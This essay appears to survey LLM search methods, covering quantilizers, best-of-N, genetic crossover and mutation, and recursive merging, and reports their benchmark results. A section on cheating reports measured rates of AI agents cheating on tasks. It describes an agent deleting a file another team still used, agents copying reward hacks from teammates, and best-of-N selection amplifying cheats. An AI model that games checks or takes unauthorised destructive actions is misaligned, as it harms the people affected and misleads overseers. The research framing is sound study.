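Suppose the model writes output y with probability p(y), and the outputs in the top fraction have a total probability of q. The quantilizer picks each of these outputs with probability p(y)/q and never picks the others, so its expected cost is the sum of p(y)/q × cost(y) over the top fraction. Adding the remaining outputs to the sum cannot decrease it, because no cost is negative. The sum over all outputs is 1/q times the model's ordinary expected cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most that amount.

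This limit holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, and however badly the reviewers misjudge them. When the quantilizer picks from the top 20%, no harm can become more than five times as likely as in a single ordinary output. For best-of-16, the limit is sixteen times. Under the gain formula, the quantilizer has an intensity of 1.40 and best-of-16 has 1.77, so the quantilizer's expected gain is about a fifth smaller. Best-of-5 has the same fivefold limit as the quantilizer, but an intensity of only 1.16.

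An exact quantilizer requires a very large pool, but a small run can approximate it. If the clinic draws sixteen plans and picks one of the top four at random, no output becomes more than four times (16/4) as likely as in a single draw. In the earlier example, where quality fell from 9 to 4 in the top tenth of the scores, a random choice from the top four has an expected quality of 7.3, about a point higher than the top plan's 6.4. If the reviewers were reliable and quality kept rising to 10 at the very top, the random choice would average 8.5, about a point lower than the top plan's 9.4.

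The limit is a multiple of the ordinary expected harm, so it offers little protection if the model often writes harmful plans. If 10% of ordinary plans would harm patients, every plan in the top 5% could be harmful and the limit would still hold. The limit also covers only one round, because later rounds start from candidates that selection has already changed. After a sound, exact check, the highest verified result is the best one, so choosing at random makes no sense.

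### Cheating as a rare output

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives a realistic rate for one kind of rare output. It reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

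As an illustration, suppose each run has a 4.1% chance of cheating, independently of the others. The chance that a set of sixteen runs contains at least one cheat is:

1 − (1 − 0.041)^16 = 49%

If a cheat also scores higher than any honest attempt, best-of-16 selects a cheat about half of the time, twelve times as often as a single run. Picking at random from the four highest-scoring outputs would reduce this to 16%. If a single run cheats 0.8% of the time, sixteen runs contain at least one cheat 12% of the time.

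The rates are uncertain. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, under the same assumptions, between 18% and 73% of sets would contain a cheat.

The assumption that every run has the same chance of cheating probably makes the figure too high. If an agent always cheated in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, its average rate would be 4%, but only 4% of sets would contain a cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) describes a similar pattern on a different benchmark, where Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall but two environments accounted for most of the cheating. So for most tasks a set of sixteen runs may contain no cheats, while for a few tasks nearly every set contains several.

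Runs that can see one another's work are not independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed the check, 94% of agents cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so showing a model failed candidates as a warning could backfire. Generating all sixteen candidates separately avoids this problem, but crossover and mutation put earlier candidates into the prompt.

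## Breeding new candidates by crossover and mutation

Crossover and mutation can produce candidates that are better than any in the original pool. Systems that use them over several rounds run some version of a genetic algorithm.

### The genetic loop

HypoEvolve, the drug-search system built by Liu and colleagues, follows the standard loop closely:

1. Write six starting hypotheses from the scientific literature.
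2. Have a reviewer compare every pair, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to turn the verdicts into scores.
3. Choose a parent by drawing two hypotheses at random and taking the one with the higher score. For crossover, choose a second parent the same way.
4. Have a model write a new hypothesis from the parent or parents. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are six new ones.
5. Score the six parents and the six offspring together.
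6. Keep the best six of the twelve and go back to step 3.
7. After three rounds, return the hypothesis with the highest score.

Step 3 is called tournament selection. Six hypotheses form fifteen pairs, and the best hypothesis wins all five of its pairs, so it wins a third of the draws. The fifth-best wins one draw in fifteen, and the weakest never wins. Top-fraction selection, which the clinic uses, gives every survivor the same chance of becoming a parent and the other candidates none.

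Scoring parents and offspring together prevents a bad rewrite from replacing a good hypothesis unless the reviewer makes a mistake, but it also lets a lucky hypothesis survive for several rounds. A HypoEvolve run makes 167 comparisons, while comparing every pair afresh each round would take 15 + 3 × 66 = 213. The difference is almost exactly the number of pairs of surviving parents, so the program probably reuses old verdicts. Reusing them saves money but preserves any wins that a hypothesis got by luck in round one.

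Other systems protect new candidates. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) evolves instructions for language models and rates them with Elo. A new prompt needs many matches before its rating is accurate, and an old prompt's rating changes slowly, so the system reserves some places in each round for offspring.

A program with an exact check can stop when it finds a valid answer, but reviewers' votes provide no such stopping point. Nair and colleagues admit that their system can run indefinitely for marginal gains. External measures of HypoEvolve's results suggest that a few rounds are enough. Liu and colleagues calculated how much better each drug scored in its proposed cancer than in other cancers. On laboratory data, two-thirds of the improvement came in the first round. On a second measure, the match between drugs and cancers was best after round two and slightly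 worse after round three.

### What the prompts ask for

In John Holland's original algorithm, crossover cuts two strings at the same place and swaps the ends. This works badly on sentences. Suppose one of the clinic's plans begins "Send a text reminder two days before each visit" and another begins "Offer a free minibus from villages without a bus". Swapping everything after the fourth word gives "Send a text reminder from villages without a bus" and "Offer a free minibus two days before each visit". The results are grammatical but don't make sense as plans.

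A language model can instead combine the meanings of the two sentences. It might propose texting every patient two days ahead and letting those without a bus reply to reserve a minibus seat. Neither parent mentions replying, and crossover by prompting often includes some mutation of this kind.

HypoEvolve has two crossover prompts and two mutation prompts. The "combination" crossover prompt instructs the model to combine the strongest parts of each parent, keep useful mechanisms and fix known weaknesses. The "inspiration" crossover prompt instructs it to write a different explanation, using the parents as starting points. For mutation, one prompt instructs the model to keep the parent's argument but change the drug, and the other instructs it to question the parent's assumptions and use the parent only for analogy.

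For an eye cancer, one parent hypothesis was that the drug vorinostat could push tumour cells back towards normal development, and another was that it could block the signals keeping them alive. Crossover produced a hypothesis linking both effects to tumours that lack a particular gene, along with an experiment to test the link. In another case, mutation replaced a hypothesis about blocking growth signals in sarcomas with one about using a different drug to weaken the tumour's defences against oxidation.

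Prompts that merged two good answers (combination) were much less likely to produce a final hypothesis than prompts that asked for a new answer with the old ones in view (inspiration). Combination produced 23% of all offspring but only 7 of the 94 final hypotheses, while inspiration produced 28% of offspring and 53 final hypotheses. Prompts to change the drug produced 17% of offspring and 23 final hypotheses. These counts depend on the reviewer's preferences.

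Some systems don't separate crossover from mutation. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, give the model one to five parents and ask for one improved solution. Others keep Holland's division. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), mutation means asking the model for an improved version of one program, and crossover means showing it two programs as examples and asking for a child that combines elements of both.

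### Selection pressure and premature convergence

Selection pressure is the advantage that high-scoring candidates have in producing offspring. Too little pressure wastes LLM calls on weak parents, while too much causes premature convergence, in which one candidate's descendants fill the population before the search has explored the alternatives. Crossover then produces little that is new because the parents are nearly identical.

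A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose offspring are copies of their parents, they replace the whole population each round, and the program draws the k contestants in each tournament independently. The best of n candidates then has, on average, roughly this share of the population after t rounds:

share = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(k^t)

With sixteen candidates and tournaments of two, the leading candidate's share of the pool grows from 6% to 64% after four rounds and 98% after six. With tournaments of four, it reaches 98% after three rounds. Keeping only the top quarter quadruples the leader's share each round, so it reaches 100% after two. Real offspring differ from their parents, which slows the process, but the clinic's three-round run is long enough for one idea to take over.

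The model that writes the offspring can also reduce variety. Random changes to a string don't favour particular structures, but *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that mutation by LLMs seems to push programs towards some of them. It also notes that designers have added safeguards for diversity since the earliest systems that used LLMs for mutation.

### Islands

One remedy is to split the population into islands, which are groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. The clinic could run four islands of four plans each, with one island for each of transport, reminders, opening hours and staffing. If the reviewers slightly preferred reminders, a single population might soon contain only reminder plans. With islands, a transport plan competes only with other transport plans until the islands exchange candidates.

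*TIDE* (2026) describes how more links between islands spread good traits faster but preserve less local variety. Most LLM systems use fixed isolation or random exchange, although older research on genetic algorithms includes methods that change the links when the search stalls.

*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking search results, adds a grid to each island. The grid sorts programs by length and by how much they differ from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program, so an unusual program can survive without being the best overall.

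Islands preserve less variety when one model generates the candidates for all of them, because it tends to produce similar candidates on each island. *DEI* (2026) uses models from different families in different parts of the search, so that variety comes more from differences between the models than from chance.

Lee and colleagues tested islands in their system, Mind Evolution, which has four of them. In every round, each island copies its five best plans to the next island. Every three rounds, the program clears the two islands with the lowest average scores and refills them with plans that a model picks from the top fifteen in the whole population. The model is instructed to choose plans that differ substantially from each other.

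On ten-city trip-planning problems, Mind Evolution solved 87.5% with four islands and 77.4% with one large population, using up to 800 candidates in both cases. This supports using islands, but the test set probably had only about 40 problems, which would make the difference about four problems.

### Breeding with an exact check

Mind Evolution shows what the loop can do when scores are reliable. The tasks are to write travel and meeting plans in ordinary language, and a program checks each plan against the requirements. In each step, the model first plays a critic who reads the parents and the checker's comments, then an author who writes a new plan. The table shows the share of problems solved with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model.

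| Method | Travel plans | City trips | Meetings | Cost per travel plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% | $0.001 |
| Best of up to 800 | 55.6% | 77.2% | 69.4% | $0.47 |
| Ten plans, each revised separately | 82.8% | 74.4% | 62.0% | $2.75 |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 96.2% | 85.0% | $0.29 |

Mind Evolution won on all three tasks. It was also cheaper than best-of-N on travel plans because it usually found a valid plan sooner.

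But these results don't show that crossover and selection were responsible. The travel task has unstated rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, which the checker's comments reveal. Lee and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did badly because it never received those comments, and their tests support this. Without the critic, the comments and two smaller aids, the genetic loop solved 46.1% of the travel problems, fewer than best-of-N. Adding the critic raised this to 71.1%, extra instructions for the task then raised it to 76.1%, and the checker's comments raised it to 91.1%.

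The fairest comparison is with the plans that the program revised separately, because those revisions also used the critic and the comments. Mind Evolution beat them by 13 to 23 percentage points and made fewer model calls on each task. Combining and selecting plans therefore seems to help, provided that the model is also told what was wrong with the earlier ones.

### HypoEvolve and its controls

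HypoEvolve has no exact check during the search, so its result depends on a reviewer. All the agents in the experiments used GPT-5.4 mini, and every method had to choose from the same 61 drugs. Liu and colleagues kept two databases out of the search: DepMap, which supplied the laboratory data, and Open Targets, which rates the evidence linking genes to diseases.

| Method | DepMap | Open Targets | Model calls | Cost per run |
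|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.039 | 0.163 | 1 | $0.004 |
| Best of a fixed pool of fifteen | 0.036 | 0.175 | 227 | $0.55 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.115 | 0.329 | 31 | $0.09 |
| HypoEvolve | 0.171 | 0.426 | 206 | $0.56 |

Tree of Thoughts develops hypotheses in steps and keeps the most promising at each step. It scored two-thirds as high as HypoEvolve on DepMap at a sixth of the cost, and HypoEvolve's lead over it on Open Targets could be due to chance.

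Open Targets is also the weaker of the two measures. Liu and colleagues used seven cancers to pick one drug, then gave that drug as the answer for the other 27. This constant answer scored 0.483 on Open Targets, compared with 0.429 for HypoEvolve, so a method can evidently do well on this measure by naming a drug linked to many cancers. The DepMap measure subtracts a drug's general effect, and HypoEvolve beat the constant answer on that measure.

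The fixed pool scored low on DepMap even after its reviewer had compared every pair, probably because the reviewer failed to pick out the good hypotheses, not because there were none. When Liu and colleagues used the outside data to pick the best of six single answers, HypoEvolve's lead on DepMap shrank to 0.032, which could be chance, so good hypotheses were often available from the start.

Another control suggests how the loop avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues replaced the tournaments with a random choice of parents and changed nothing else. Compared with random choice, choosing parents by score raised the DepMap score of the weakest hypothesis in the final population by 0.088 and the average by 0.075. The best hypothesis improved by only 0.015, which was not statistically detectable. The results on Open Targets had the same pattern.

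A better average helps because the final choice is unreliable. Suppose six hypotheses have true scores of 9, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and after several rounds the scores are 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6. The best score is unchanged, but a random pick now averages 7.5 instead of 3.3. Guided parent choice improved the hypotheses that HypoEvolve returned by 0.156 on Open Targets and by 0.090 on DepMap, although the DepMap result was just short of statistical significance. If this explanation is right, the loop mainly makes good answers more common and does little to extend what the model can propose.

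The tests of crossover and mutation are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues removed crossover, mutation or both on eight cancers. With both removed, the program could only copy and rerank its starting hypotheses. The DepMap score rose by 0.034 and the Open Targets score fell by 0.121, but no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Larger populations and longer runs also had mixed effects. The operators' value in this system is unproven, though eight cancers are too few to rule it out.

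### Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *Nature* 2026) describes the best-known system of this kind. A scientist states a research goal, and a supervisor program divides the work among specialised agents, all of which run Google's Gemini 2.0 with different prompts.

A generation agent reads the literature and writes hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews them and can search the web. A ranking agent compares them in an Elo tournament. The leading hypotheses get a debate of several turns, while the others get a single comparison. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that the ranking agent can compare them with each other more often. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or rethinks the top-ranked hypotheses. It keeps the originals, and the new versions must also compete in the tournament.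 A meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the program adds the summary to the other agents' prompts.

Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses rose throughout the runs. Co-Scientist gave those ratings itself, so they are useful only if they track correctness. To test this, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, including among answers to the same question. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time.

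Unlike exam questions, new hypotheses have no known answer. In a test closer to research, Gottweis and colleagues checked whether the system could arrive at the findings of 200 recent biology papers without seeing them. A correct hypothesis got a higher review score than an incorrect one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the meta-review agent's summary raised this to 60%. These figures are for the written reviews, not the tournament, but they suggest that results on exam questions are a poor guide to how well the system judges new ideas. Nair and colleagues also found that Elo ratings in their own system correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 to 0.16).

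Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 research goals. On 11 of them, experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models and gave it the best average rank, 2.36. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so the lead is small, and it rests on only 11 goals. On GPQA, the evolution agent's best rewrites were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best original answers. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 11 points.

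The laboratory tests are the most impressive evidence. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked drug proposals for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In one leukaemia cell line it worked at an eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-leukaemic control cells, but two other leukaemia lines needed five to ten times as much as the control cells.

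For liver scarring, the system proposed three new drug targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. In a third project, microbiologists asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which they had already worked out but not yet published. Within two days, the system produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their answer.

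Some of Co-Scientist's ideas are clearly good, but these tests don't show how much the tournament or evolution contributed. In the drug and liver projects, experts chose which top-ranked hypotheses to test. Nobody tested low-ranked hypotheses or single answers from Gemini alongside them, and either might have done as well after the same expert screening. Liu and colleagues built a simplified version of Co-Scientist, without crossover or mutation, and on DepMap it scored within 0.007 of a single answer. This result is weak evidence about the full system, but it shows that generation, ranking and feedback are not always enough to improve much on a single answer.

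### When reviewers choose the parents

A reviewer that is good at picking the final answer may be bad at picking parents. *EvoOtter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a system that writes tests to reproduce reported software bugs. A correct test fails on the faulty code and passes once a developer has fixed the bug. The system runs before the fix exists, so it can't fully check its tests.

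EvoOtter starts with eight tests, keeps four, rewrites them through crossover, keeps two, rewrites those, and keeps one. To choose which tests to keep, it usually makes small random changes to the code and counts how many alter each test's output. The researchers compared this method with random choice and with an LLM reviewer asked to preserve both quality and diversity. The table shows the share of bugs in two benchmarks for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up with a correct test.

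| Selection rule | Without crossover | With crossover |
|---|---|---|
| LLM reviewer | 60.1% and 44.5% | 63.9% and 48.3% |
| Counting altered outputs | 54.6% and 41.4% | 65.9% and 51.9% |
| Random choice | not reported | 64.4% and 49.6% |

Without crossover, the LLM reviewer did better than counting altered outputs, but with crossover it came last. It was best at keeping correct tests in the first cut, from eight to four, and then fell behind both other rules. In the end it trailed random choice by only two bugs out of 449 on one benchmark and five out of 389 on the other, so the two were practically equal. The result is still surprising, because the reviewer had read the bug reports and the tests' output.

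Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the reviewer kept choosing similar tests, which left crossover with less variety to combine. When none of the surviving tests was correct, crossover on the first benchmark produced a correct test 6.1% of the time after selection by the reviewer and 12.3% after random selection. On the second benchmark, the rates were 6.1% and 8.7%. However, the two selection methods left different sets of cases, and a better reviewer would leave mainly the hardest bugs in this group, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers did not measure the variety of the surviving tests directly.

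A cautious approach for the clinic would be to let the reviewers pick two of the four parents and to draw the other two at random from the next six plans. The clinic can still choose the highest-scoring plan at the end.

### Giving the writer more than a score

Crossover was the most valuable part of EvoOtter, improving on the usual rule by more than ten percentage points on both benchmarks. The crossover prompt contains the bug report, all the surviving tests and their output, and the model writes the whole next set in one call. As in Mind Evolution, the prompt includes evidence of what went wrong as well as the parents.

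*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of evidence more directly. It designs AI agents by evolving programs that organise a model's work, for example by having it draft an answer, check it and revise it. The population has five programs, and each round adds two. GRAFT chooses parents by score, but the crossover prompt also includes up to three successful and six failed runs from each parent, leaving out the correct answers. The runs come from the scoring step, so collecting them requires no extra tests.

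The researchers compared this with the same search without the sample runs. On school maths problems in eleven languages, the sample runs raised accuracy from 56.7% to 91.6%. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, they raised it only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The difference probably comes from the type of mistake. Many of the maths failures occurred because the programs returned answers in a format that the scorer rejected. This is obvious from a few error messages but not from a score of 40%, and one correction fixes every case. Part of the large gain therefore comes from correcting the format rather than from better mathematics. Failures on the puzzles have no such common cause, so seeing a few of them helps less.

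In one run on a code-reasoning task, the starting programs often found the right values but packed them together in a way that caused an error. The best of them solved 43.8% of the validation problems, which were used for scoring. The model added a step in round 5 to check how many values the code expects, banned the faulty format in round 6, and added automatic unpacking in round 10. By round 12, the best program solved 72.7% of the validation problems and 68.0% of new ones.

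Selection scores usually overestimate how well the winner will do on new problems, and the overestimate was larger on ARC. In one experiment with a smaller model, the selected program scored about 63% on the problems used for selection and 49.2% on new ones. The three rival methods had even larger gaps. Even with more informative crossover, the winner still needs to be tested on new problems.

Evidence from reviewers may help in the same way, though it is harder to trust. Nair and colleagues put the transcript of a debate between two model agents into the crossover prompt. Replacing the debate with a single verdict lowered accuracy on a customer-service task from 83.7% to 74.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the debates helped by producing better verdicts, better notes for the writer, or both.

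Because the clinic can't run its plans and collect the errors, it could ask its receptionists to note where each of the four surviving plans would break down on a busy morning, then include those notes in the crossover prompts. A note such as "Nobody is free to make the calls before nine" describes a problem the model can fix, which a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't.

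## Merging candidates without scoring them

Crossover prompts show a model good candidates picked by reviewers and ask for a better one. Some systems skip the reviewers and show a model the original request with several unscored candidates, then ask for one improved answer. The clinic could put four of its sixteen plans into a prompt and ask the model to combine their useful ideas and correct their mistakes. A single merge stops there, while a repeated merge produces a population of merged answers and then merges those.

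### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Venkatraman and colleagues developed a repeated version called Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA). Its settings are the population size N, the group size K and the number of rounds T.

1. Ask the model the question N times.
2. Draw N random groups of K candidates each. A candidate can be in several groups or in none.
3. For each group, give the model the question and the K candidates, and ask for a single improved solution.
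4. Replace the old population with the N new solutions, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until round T.
5. Return one solution from the last population at random.

One example problem is to find the sum of all divisors of 9! that end in 1. 9! has 160 divisors, and one of the four candidates contained a long list of cases. Another used the fact that a number ending in 1 can't be even, but at first left out the factor 7. The merged solution used this shortcut and included the 7, which left only ten numbers to check. Three of them end in 1 (1, 21 and 81), so the answer is 103.

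The main experiments used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. The table shows the share of problems solved. In self-refinement, the model revises a single answer ten times.

| Task | Single answer | Self-refinement | Majority vote | One merge | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 43.9% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (maths) | 27.2% | 39.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
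| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | 51.4% | not possible | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Logic games | 53.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | 42.3% | 49.2% | 46.1% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 43.5% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

RSA came first on every task except SuperGPQA, where voting won by 0.8 percentage points. That is eight questions out of 1,000 in a single run, so the difference could be chance. Voting also suits SuperGPQA because its questions are multiple choice. Programs and the clinic's plans rarely match, so they can't be counted as votes, which makes merging more attractive for them.

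Some of these comparisons favour RSA because it generates about 160 solutions per problem, while self-refinement generates about ten and a single merge needs only five. Majority voting also used 160 answers, but RSA uses extra compute because each merge has to read four full solutions first.

Raising the group size K from 1 to 2 gave the largest gain, and groups of more than three added little on most tasks. Running more rounds (T) nearly always helped, although accuracy on the pattern puzzles fell after the fifth round. Increasing the population size N helped at first, but the largest population, with 32 candidates, did slightly worse on AIME and the logic games. Good reasoning takes more rounds to spread through a large population, so N should grow only if K or T can grow too.

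The method also works with larger models. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, RSA raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%. This was higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think's score, at about a tenth of the cost.

### Accuracy climbs towards coverage

Venkatraman and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a random pick rose towards the population's coverage over the rounds. Coverage stayed roughly level on the maths problems and fell by 6% to 8% on the programming problems.

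The gap between accuracy and coverage shows how much merging could still improve accuracy. Once it closes, further rounds probably won't help. Measuring the gap requires problems with known answers. Since coverage rarely rose, RSA seems mainly to make existing correct answers more common, much like the scored genetic search in HypoEvolve.

Coverage can fall because RSA keeps no old candidates, so a correct answer survives only if a merge reproduces it. Suppose one candidate in sixteen is correct, and merges that don't include it always fail. Each group of four has a 4 in 16 chance of including it, so it appears in four groups on average. If a merge of one correct and three wrong candidates gives the correct answer with probability s, the next population contains 4s correct answers on average. The chance that it contains none is:

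chance of losing the answer = (1 − s × K/N)^N

If the model does no better than picking one of the four at random, s is 0.25. The average number of correct answers then stays at one, but the correct answer disappears 36% of the time in a single round. If s is 0.5, the average doubles to two, and the correct answer still disappears 12% of the time.

Singh and colleagues saw coverage fall in the same way on programming problems with two models. Choosing among the original candidates by pairwise comparison solved 76% of one set with 48 comparisons per problem, more than RSA reached at any point. They also combined the two methods on AIME 2025. After every two rounds of merging, the model compared the candidates in pairs, and only the better half went into the next groups. This reached 93.3% and took less time than plain RSA needed for a similar result. When the model instead scored each candidate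 separately, progress was slower than with no scoring, so an explicit reviewer helps only if it is good enough.

Merging also depends on a skill that some models lack. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model trained only on basic text prediction. When it merged its own answers, its average accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 15.5% to 11.5% over three rounds. Ordinary training on reasoning problems does not reliably teach the skill. Venkatraman and colleagues found that RSA performed worse after such training on four of five tasks. Adding merge prompts to the training data usually fixed this.

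### Can a right answer come from wrong ones?

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models can't build correct solutions from incorrect ones. In their first tests, accuracy after repeated merging never exceeded the original coverage of four candidates. This evidence is indirect, because merges could create some correct answers while losing others. In their later results, a model trained to merge by the method from *The Majority is not always right* did exceed that limit, reaching 31.5% accuracy after three rounds, compared with an original four-candidate coverage of 27.4%. This doesn't prove that models can build correct solutions from incorrect ones, because a merged answer can draw on more than four original candidates over several rounds.

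*Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a clear counterexample. Its merge prompt tells the model to check the candidates' shared steps only briefly and to concentrate on where they disagree. A program repeats the merges until all the answers in a round are the same.

The problem was to count the ways of placing white and black chips on a five-by-five grid so that each row and each column contains only one colour and no chip can be added without breaking that rule. The four merges in the first round gave 1024, 13806, 1024 and 122, all wrong. Two of the four merges in the second round gave the correct answer, 902, and all four did in the third.

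The answer 1024 comes from giving each of the five rows and five columns one of two colours, which makes 2^10 combinations. But if every row is white, a black column would have to be empty, and a white chip could still be added to it. The rows and columns must therefore use the same set of colours. There is one way for everything to be white, one way for everything to be black, and 30 × 30 = 900 ways for both colours to appear among the rows and among the columns, for a total of 902.

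One of the first-round solutions that gave 1024 lists 902 among "other proposed counts" and rejects it, which suggests that an original candidate had found it. The solution that gave 13806 also calculates 902 correctly as an intermediate step. In this example, a correct minority answer was lost and then recovered, partly from correct work in a wrong solution. A vote on final answers could not have recovered it after the first round.

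A better test uses only wrong attempts and compares the result with solving the problem afresh. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models eight attempts that had all reached wrong answers. A small Qwen3 model that merged them in a prompt solved 33% of AIME 2025 problems, where a vote would score zero. But the same model solved 72% without the attempts when it had a large reasoning budget. Many of the correct answers from merging could therefore be fresh solutions, and the wrong attempts seem to have done more harm than good.

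Wu and colleagues propose briefly training a small add-on to the model on the eight attempts, then having the model answer without the attempts in its prompt. This raised the result on wrong attempts to 70%. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the method scored 4.5 percentage points below the model working alone when every attempt was wrong, but 10 points above it when the sets could include up to three correct attempts.

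### Which models should supply the candidates?

Merging became popular with *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Mixture-of-Agents arranges models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers the request, and each model in the next layer reads all of those answers before writing its own. Using only open models, it scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. A GPT-4-based reviewer assigns these scores, so they partly measure that reviewer's preferences.

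Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether merging works better with answers from different models. Merging six answers from the best of six models scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for merging answers from all six. The best model scored 53.1% alone and the weakest 25.4%, so the mixture included much worse candidates. Across more than 70 sets of candidates for each of three tasks, both quality and variety improved the merged answers, but quality had the larger effect.

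In a separate test, Li and colleagues started with 30 merged answers from one model. Adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding one that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%.

The results also depend on which model does the merging. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Llama 3.3 reached 62% accuracy on AIME 2024 when it merged candidates from four models, compared with 23% when it merged only its own. The same change lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the four, from 88% to 84%, apparently because weak candidates misled it.

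Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, argue that candidates should complement one another and the merging model. In their extreme example, the answer to a question is yes if an odd number of three clues are true. The merging model and two other models each know a different clue. Either of the other two alone does no better than guessing, but with both, the merging model is always right. Choosing models by accuracy or by disagreement would miss this pair, and so would the information measure that Turkmen and colleagues use.

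Their most thorough method adds source models one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the merged answers on 400 questions with known answers. On AIME problems turned into multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 65.4% with the five sources it chose, 37.7% with the five most accurate sources, and 44.8% with the five that GPT-5.2 rated highest. But accuracy reached 65.8% when the merging model was simply given shortened versions of the answers from all 40 sources, and in the other five settings the one-at-a-time method beat this simpler option by only 1 to 2.4 percentage points. Choosing sources one at a time also took about 16,000 calls, which makes sense only for a task that will come up many times.

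### The merging model still judges

A model that merges candidates still has to choose between their ideas, even though it assigns no scores. If four plans disagree about whether to phone patients or text them, the merged plan must do one, both or neither. The model makes that choice as it writes, and its biases toward a certain length, tone or familiar ideas can affect it just as they would affect a score. The arithmetic for a lone correct answer also applies to a convincing wrong idea, which spreads if more than one merge in four keeps it.

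Zhang and colleagues changed only how a prompt presented five candidates and found signs that position and reputation influenced the merging model's output. In most comparisons, accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points higher when the stronger sources came last than when they came first. Telling the model how accurate each source was raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on one benchmark but lowered it by 2 to 3 on another.

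*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines cases in which at least one of eight attempts was right but the merged answer was wrong. The merging model had found the correct information but misread or ignored it in 68% of 19 cases from Humanity's Last Exam and 58% of 45 cases from a set of research questions. It failed to find the information in only about a tenth of the cases in each set.

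These errors are harder to inspect than a reviewer's. A table of scores shows which plan lost and by how much, and a program can use it to measure noise or compare reviewers. Merging leaves no such record, and a good idea can be lost without anyone rejecting it. The clinic could ask the model to list what it kept and dropped from each plan, though judges' explanations can omit what swayed them. A more reliable check is to run the same merge several times with the plans in different orders and see which ideas appear consistently. The clinic should also save the original plans so that reviewers can compare them with the merged one and restore anything useful that it lost.

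## How repeated selection amplifies reviewers' errors

Crossover and mutation can copy a feature that reviewers overrate, such as tidy headings, into many new plans. In the next round, reviewers favour the plans with the most of that feature, so the error can grow from round to round.

### How a shared error grows

The breeders' formula for the gain in quality works for any trait that affects the score:

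change in a trait per round = selection intensity × covariance of trait and score / standard deviation of score

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose each of the clinic's plans has a score that is the sum of its quality, its polish and random noise, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73, and its covariance with both quality and polish is 1. Keeping the top 20% of a large pool gives a selection intensity of 1.40, so average quality and average polish each rise by 1.40 × 1 / 1.73 = 0.81.

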